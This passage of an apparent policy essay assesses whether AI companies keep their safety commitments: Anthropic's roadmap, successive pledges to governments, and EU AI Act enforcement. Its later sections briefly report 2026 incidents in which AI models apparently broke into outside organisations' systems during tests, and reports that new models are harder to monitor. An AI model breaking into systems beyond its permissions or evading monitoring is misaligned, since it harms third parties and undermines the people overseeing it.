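Postponing the prototype may have been good management, because a company that can fix known weaknesses now shouldn't neglect them to meet a deadline for an experiment. If Anthropic's explanation is accurate, the people stayed on security work. But the deadline did little to bind Anthropic, which added four and a half months to a six-week goal and only had to give a paragraph of explanation.

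The other moonshot project was a way to sign a model's output so that anyone checking it can tell which weights produced it. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model. Anthropic built the prototype on time and began signing all the output its models produce internally, which has exposed one harmless glitch. It then renamed the project "inference verification" because it thought "provable" in the old name implied a narrower technique than it needed. The new name also makes it easier to count a less rigorous method as a success.

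### The retired goal on Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The company set out to keep the public version current, check training data for conflicts with the document, and test finished models more systematically. The tests would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and include thorough red-teaming of Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe.

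In July, Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public text from 90 days after a relevant internal update to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the updated text. If Anthropic revised the text internally on January 1 and first deployed such a model on June 1, its deadline would move from April 1 to August 30. Anthropic called this a clarification and may have always meant the later deadline, but the new wording allows more delay.

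The goal was due on October 1. On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date and used interpretability in all its recent safety reports on new models. It had done less red-teaming than it intended and gave no reason. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February that its red-teaming was limited and that it needed to do more, so the shortfall doesn't look like a failure of foresight.

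Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking training data against the Constitution, because the checks had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. That was a sensible reason to stop, but the goal covered only conflicts that Claude could detect, so the results are little evidence about subtler ones.

Anthropic then retired the whole goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. It plans to publish more of its thinking but hasn't said when. For now, the roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none specifically for alignment.

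### The policy goals

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered it on June 10, three weeks before the deadline for the policy goal. In July, Anthropic decided that the framework fulfilled the goal. The original aim was a "regulatory ladder" to manage risks worldwide, with requirements that might eventually resemble those for nuclear energy, but Anthropic (2026) presented the framework as near-term steps for governments. A strict grader might have called that a partial success. Anthropic later decided that it also needed to consider proposals on the speed of development.

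The next deadline is December 15, 2026, for the proposal on embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer. Anthropic says the proposal will cover how to fund them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. On November 24 the goal was still open, and Anthropic had posted no progress on it. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation on embedded evaluators and the pace of development. Anthropic may count some of this towards its two open policy goals, as it did with the June framework.

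### Which work would have happened anyway

Downs and colleagues warned that states keep most of their treaties partly because they sign undemanding ones. Anthropic states how confident it is of meeting each goal, which makes it easier to check whether its own goals are undemanding. It was "highly confident" about both goals due in April, so meeting them on time is weak evidence that the roadmap binds it.

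Anthropic's explanations suggest that several other goals also had little effect on what it did. It declined to set a second data-retention goal because it thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. It said its alignment assessments were already fairly similar to what the Constitution goal required. The *Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic had also been advising policymakers for years, so it would probably have published policy proposals without a deadline.

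Anthropic added the goal on embedded evaluators on October 19, after it had begun using them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space and broad access to internal systems by October 15.

It is harder to tell whether the roadmap caused the automated red-teaming. Anthropic had practical reasons to want a test that takes two days rather than several months, but it might have started later without a public goal. The moonshot projects are perhaps the work the roadmap is most likely to have caused. Extreme security slows researchers down and few customers would notice it, so Anthropic could well have put off such projects until a serious attack made them urgent.

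Even so, there is little public evidence that the roadmap has bound Anthropic. The company wrote that its goals could require "sacrifices" from parts of the business and conflict with commercial priorities. In the twelve updates it posted through October, it never mentions delaying a product or giving up revenue to meet a goal. The only trade-off it describes in detail is between two security goals. Anthropic may have made sacrifices it did not report, and the more demanding goals are still to come. Recording and monitoring all critical AI development, for example, could be expensive and unpopular with the researchers being monitored.

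### What Anthropic can show by grading itself

Anthropic's updates are more informative than most company progress reports. Anthropic keeps the old wording, so anyone can see when it moved a date or narrowed a goal, and it recorded the correction of a mistyped deadline. It also volunteered that it had done less red-teaming than planned, whereas the public learned from anonymous sources that OpenAI's Superalignment team had not received the computing power it was promised.

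Anthropic employees see the full roadmap, so they can check some things that outsiders can't. In March, Anthropic published an updated policy against retaliation that gives employees more ways to report possible violations of its scaling policy. Missing a roadmap goal doesn't violate the scaling policy, but misreporting one might.

Other claims are almost impossible for outsiders to check. Anthropic will decide whether it has completed a "strong majority" of its security improvements, and some of the details are secret for good reason. It could reach that majority by finishing the easy items first.

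Anthropic can also make honest mistakes, as it did in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

In August, Anthropic corrected another part of the same report after discovering that its biological weapons filters weren't running on platforms where contractors chat with its models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and considered other undiscovered problems of this kind more likely than before. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its reports can only disclose the gaps it has found.

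Independent graders would help with both problems. METR would be well placed to grade the roadmap too, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic has said its own Risk Reports will cover changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.

### A plan that ends in July 2027

At its launch, the roadmap covered about sixteen months. This short horizon avoids much of what Popper and Hayek objected to, since Anthropic doesn't need to know what AI will be like in 2035 to improve its security this year. Unlike OpenAI's Superalignment plan, the roadmap has intermediate targets, so outsiders can tell whether Anthropic is on schedule, though it comes with no guaranteed budget or staff. Anthropic has invited other developers to publish similar roadmaps, which would allow a closer comparison.

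But sixteen months may be a long time in AI development. In the roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The month it first published this forecast, it also wrote in its Risk Report that its best model was still far from full automation. METR objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

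Anthropic expected to achieve most of its goals before then. It has finished the moonshot prototypes, the automated red-teaming and a set of policy proposals. Automated attack investigations and company-wide monitoring are due on January 1, which leaves almost no room for delay. The roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place, although Anthropic has retired the goal that covered them.

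Anthropic's broadest security goal, to finish a "strong majority" of its own security list, isn't due until July 2027. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models can automate research this well be able to show that even teams backed by leading states are unlikely to steal or misuse them. If such models arrive in early 2027, Anthropic could have them for several months before the goal is due.

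## Promises AI companies made to governments

Anthropic can revise its roadmap at any time. Promises to a government should be harder to drop, because the government can respond to a broken promise by opening an investigation or passing a law. AI companies have made such promises in four main rounds since 2023.

| Round | Who agreed | What they promised | Deadline | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
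| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework, and don't build or release a model whose risks exceed its limits | February 2025 | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 29, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | None at first; later December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None |
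| Dumfries House Principles, December 4, 2026 | Companies that helped draft them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten general principles | None | None |

### Eight commitments to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises, to the Biden administration. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

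In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration was also preparing an executive order and intended to pursue legislation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Congress has passed no such law, so the promises arguably still stand, though a company could claim that European or Californian rules have replaced them.

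The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply if a company's next model only matched them. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Each indicator was worth one point, which a company got only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

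The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had joined only five months before the cutoff.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. The first group's two-month head start can hardly explain the gap, since even the later group had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' businesses already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

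Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 23%. (The study's abstract gives 17% because it counts Palantir as zero, but the detailed results give Palantir full marks.) The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding reports of flaws, where eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the US government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

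Labeling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but half the companies got full marks because they didn't make models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84%.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their model weights. Secrecy is a weaker justification for the low score on rewards, because companies need to publicize a reward to attract many reports. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

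### Why a high score doesn't show that the pledge worked

Even perfect evidence that the companies behaved well would not show whether the pledge changed their behavior. For example, all 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies selling models want to advertise anyway.

To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed, but nobody collected them. Suppose the first seven signers would have scored 50% in early 2023, and similar non-signers rose from 40% to 52% over the same period. The signers' rise to 69% would be 19 points, but they would probably have gained about 12 points without the pledge, which leaves 7 for its effect. Even those 7 points might reflect plans that led the companies to sign in the first place. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem with treaties.

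Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies would be tempted to present themselves favorably, but outsiders could check a dated list of changes.

### The Seoul deadline

Nine of the White House signers made a second set of promises at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven other companies joined them: xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

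Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. According to a news report carried by Nordot, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. Trusted outsiders, possibly including governments, were to help define these thresholds. The frameworks were due before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

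Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they made the promise. Naver published one later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. Five companies in three countries are unlikely to have chosen those two weeks independently, so the promise probably affected when they published, and perhaps whether they did. This is the clearest sign in any of the four rounds that a promise changed what companies did, though writing a document demands much less of a company than holding back a model.

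xAI published only a draft in February and finished it in August. Two other companies were much later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, and Mistral still needed to publish a full one. IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute are harder to classify, and the signers gave nobody the job of ruling on such cases.

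Nor did meeting the deadline mean much for the quality of the document, as the low grades from Stelling and colleagues showed.

### Weakened promises in the 2026 safety index

The promise to hold back dangerous models was the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, and it has fared worse than the promise to publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the best-known example.

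The companies made these changes in their own frameworks and did not change the Seoul text. Formally, they still promise governments not to build or release a model whose risks they can't keep below a threshold. But a company that can change its threshold or add an exception to its framework can build or release the model anyway, without openly withdrawing that promise.

The index graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. One indicator was the Seoul commitments. The institute collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral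 failed.

The reviewers also worried about companies' growing work for armed forces. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. xAI and Mistral were already seeking defense work.

Anthropic kept two narrower restrictions, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. By the counterfactual test, this is better evidence that a commitment can bind a developer than anything in the Wang study, because Anthropic gave up money. But a restriction that holds can still leave out much of what people fear. When reporters pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike in the US war on Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the company's model, but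 that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

The index's grades warrant caution because the institute campaigns on the issues it grades, and two of its indicators concern its own projects. One is whether a company answered the index's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organized by the institute. A company trying to build superintelligence could hardly sign that statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

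The experts could also weight the evidence as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they all gave Anthropic roughly a C+ or disagreed widely. This edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so part of any fall in grades since the previous edition may be due to stricter criteria. Counting military work against a company is also a value judgement. Someone who thinks democracies need the best AI for their defense might consider the old bans a mistake.

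These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding on pause pledges. Anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

### "Believe", "should" and "will"

The third round was an accord with the Trump administration, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with the president on September 29, 2026, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text.

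The accord describes four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and to get problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
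4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the other three.

The Tribune says the companies "must" do these things, but the signers only "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, as a writer points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The writer's team negotiated with companies for the US government's Committee on Foreign Investment. A government lawyer would strike both words from one of the committee's agreements because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise, since a company that hires no auditor may still sincerely believe that it should. The writer found "will" only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

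This reading is right about those words but a little too harsh on the document. The companies also wrote that, whether or not anyone requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They promised to adopt the controls and audits, though without giving a date, and a company could break that promise.

The accord's content is a bigger weakness than its grammar. The auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer could therefore pass the audit with lax controls, as long as they worked as it had planned. None of the four layers requires a developer to delay a model, whatever the auditor finds, although the board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems.

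Some signers already had much of what the accord calls for. OpenAI had a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic had invited outside reviewers to examine its risk reports. xAI and Meta would have to change more to comply. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and urged Meta to set up ways of auditing its safety framework. If the accord binds anyone, its effects should appear first at those two companies.

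### The December deadlines

On December 3, 2026, the administration's AI task force met with the signers and announced deadlines. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. By then, they are also to announce a process for implementing the internal controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

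The White House used weaker language for the board committees, saying only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by January 31 to review whether the company is complying.

These dates partly fix the problem with the wording. In January, outsiders should be able to see whether each company has named an auditor, regardless of what anyone believed in September. They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good or has enough access. The auditors are also due a month before the standards they are supposed to audit, which is slightly odd but may be harmless if the auditors help improve the standards. As LaCasse notes, nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

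### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

The article in Homeland Security News Wire calls the accord toothless because it neither legally compels the signers to act nor changes their commercial incentives. By law, the foreign investment committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The article says the accord contains good ideas but leaves others to create those conditions.

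The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful. It argues that because the companies made their promises in public, federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to punish those that break them. The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that falsely says independent auditors check its models may have deceived its customers.

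The FTC has used this power against technology companies before. It accused Facebook of sharing information after telling users they could keep it private, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order that restricted what it could do. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The first breach therefore led to an enforceable order rather than a fine. The process took most of a decade, which is far too slow to stop the release of a dangerous model.

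The FTC would have trouble proving that "we believe each company should" deceived anybody, but "are committed to doing this" is a claim about what the company is doing. The accord also describes the four layers as a source of confidence for customers and the public, which would help the FTC show, as it would have to, that the claim was likely to matter to customers.

But this law mainly punishes deception, and a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting differently usually hasn't misled anyone about its current practices. The FTC might therefore be able to punish a developer that secretly skipped its audits, but would have a much weaker case against one that announced it was ending them. The threat of punishment could even encourage companies to promise less, or to hedge their promises with words like "aim" and "may".

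Cato also has concerns about this kind of enforcement. Nobody has defined "robust" controls or said whether a good audit would protect a company from being sued. A new developer that never signed the accord would have no promise to break, unless courts came to treat the accord as the normal standard of care. The accord also doesn't limit what the government may do, so officials could punish companies they disliked with little justification. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

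### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC is investigating AI companies, but not for breaking the accord, which was signed after the inquiry began. News of the inquiry came out on September 30, the day after the signing, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency launched it that summer. A New York Times story, carried by The Indian Express as *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry who said the first steps came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July.

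On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents. Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026) that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials are the most relevant to public promises, because the agency can compare what the companies told customers with their internal records. The companies' safety claims could therefore become evidence even if the FTC never mentions the accord.

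On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). As of November 4, it had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, and the investigation may end without any charge.

The inquiry may still affect the companies. Anthropic warned prospective investors that it could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models. That risk gives both companies a reason to be careful about what they claim, though the inquiry probably has more to do with the summer's break-ins than with any pledge.

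The FTC is also closely tied to the White House. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the task force that set the December deadlines. This could make enforcement more likely, because Ferguson knows what the companies agreed to do. The FTC's ties to the White House also mean the administration could ignore a breach by a company it favors and pursue a smaller breach by one it doesn't.

### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

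King Charles III launched the fourth set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, on December 4, 2026. They are named after the Scottish house where he had met technology executives in September. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped develop them.

None of the companies has formally signed the principles, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), although LaCasse calls them signatories. The companies helped draft the principles and reportedly agreed to the result. Royal sources treat this, along with the companies' attendance at the palace, as voluntary support. The principles contain no reporting duty or means of enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that published them, says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory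 system.

Most of the principles are too general for anyone to show that a company has broken them. One example is that AI should serve people and the environment, and developers should make it safe, honest and transparent by design. A few are more definite. A developer or an army could clearly violate the principle that humans should make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny a person care or liberty, and must do more than approve a machine's recommendation.

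The drafters also wanted red lines on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself, but wrote that these should require international agreement. The principles therefore leave limits on the most dangerous uses mostly to governments. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global AI agreement, which world leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027.

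## The European Union's AI Act and its postponed duties

The European Union turned its plan for AI into law more than two years before the Dumfries House Principles. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties were to start in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, the EU postponed the largest group of duties by 16 months, days before they were due to apply.

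### A draft overtaken by ChatGPT

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. It left the rules for most other software unchanged. European product-safety law takes a similar approach, which suits products whose makers know what the products will be used for.

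ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, doesn't fit that approach. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, and OpenAI can't know in advance which a customer will ask for. The draft had no rules written for general-purpose models, so the European Parliament and the member states added some during the negotiations. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. That December the negotiators settled on a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

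The Commission's first plan had therefore missed what became the most worrying part of AI within two years. Slow lawmaking helped, because if the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it would have had to reopen it almost at once. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, became important too late for lawmakers to address them in the same way while drafting the Act. In its FAQ on the Act, the Commission called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

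The table compares the original dates, preserved in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), with those that apply after the 2026 amendment.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
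| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

### Duties that depend on computing power

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission decides which models count by the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. Its 2025 guidelines set the threshold at 10^23 for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. That is ten times the 10^22 suggested in an earlier working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

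A second threshold, 10^25, matters more for frontier developers. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's concerns, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In 2024, training at this scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

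Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

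But compute is only a stand-in for ability, and the relationship between them changes. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match a 10^25 model with 1.25 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. Something like this happened within months of the Act's entry into force. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, based on its own figures of 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens. R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. Models like R1 also improve by using more compute for each answer after training, which the threshold doesn't count.

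As training runs grow, the fixed threshold also covers models further behind the leader. Suppose the largest run uses exactly 10^25 floating-point operations in one year and that figure grows fourfold annually, the lower end of the historical trend that Kolt and colleagues cite. Three years later the largest run is 64 times bigger, so a model trained with less than 2% of the leader's compute can still be subject to the strictest duties.

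The Commission would therefore have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities, but raise it to keep covering only the leading models. The right choice depends on whether an ability stays dangerous once many companies have it, as it probably does for biological weapons. The Act leans towards covering only the leading models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It can do this without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object.

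This is adaptive governance, though the article doesn't specify how much change should lead to a revision or how often anyone should check. If the threshold becomes outdated, the Commission can still decide that a model below it has an equivalent impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act, as Pinsent Masons explains. That power covers a future model like DeepSeek's, provided the Commission notices it in time.

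### The Code of Practice

The Act describes most of these duties in general terms, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act called for codes to be ready by May 2, 2025, but this one came out on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began.

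Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. A developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission promises such developers less paperwork. Some 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Signers include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* doesn't list DeepSeek as a signer either.

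xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. This was a curious choice for a company that later failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. It may mean that xAI expected the safety chapter to cost it less. Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act also thought the Code was too soft. Seven members of the European Parliament complained about its third draft, in which assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports.

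Signers of the Code's safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and bring in outside evaluators. The leading signers already had frameworks, but a regulator now receives some of the evidence. One visible result is OpenAI's May 2026 document on how its practices match European and Californian rules. But Anthropic was a signer when it dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, so the Code evidently didn't prevent a developer from weakening the most demanding part of its framework.

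### Four months of enforcement

During the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission could not fine developers that ignored them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €30 billion in sales could owe up to €900 million, far more than the $1 million maximum per violation in California's law. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

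The AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The duty to publish had applied for a year by then. Some of those companies may have had a defense, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, many companies appear to have done little until they could be fined.

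The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, so it sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

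Formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had announced no fine under the rules on general-purpose models.

A court might overturn a fine for the break-ins, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers had already questioned that reading in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The negotiators exempted research so that laboratories could experiment freely before selling anything. They don't seem to have foreseen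 that an experiment might lead to an attack on another company. If the lawyers are right, the break-ins would have happened even if OpenAI and Anthropic had followed the Act.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On paper, an implementing regulation (EUR-Lex) gives the Commission broad access. The Commission can request a model's weights and source code, or the same access that the developer's own employees have, and it can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the inspectors did. But an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test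 results.

So far, the Act's clearest effect on frontier developers is that they tell the EU more. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly, so it might have told European officials without a law, but the Act makes the EU's later questions harder to ignore. There is no public sign yet that a frontier developer has withheld a model or slowed its training because of the Act. However, the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and a fine of several hundred million euros would give developers a stronger reason to do so. Such a fine might also anger the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

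### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on November 19, 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Talks overran in April 2026 because of a dispute about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. A law isn't always harder to loosen than a company policy. The EU took about eight months to postpone the largest part of an Act it had spent more than three years writing, while Karnofsky needed a year to get Anthropic's promise changed.

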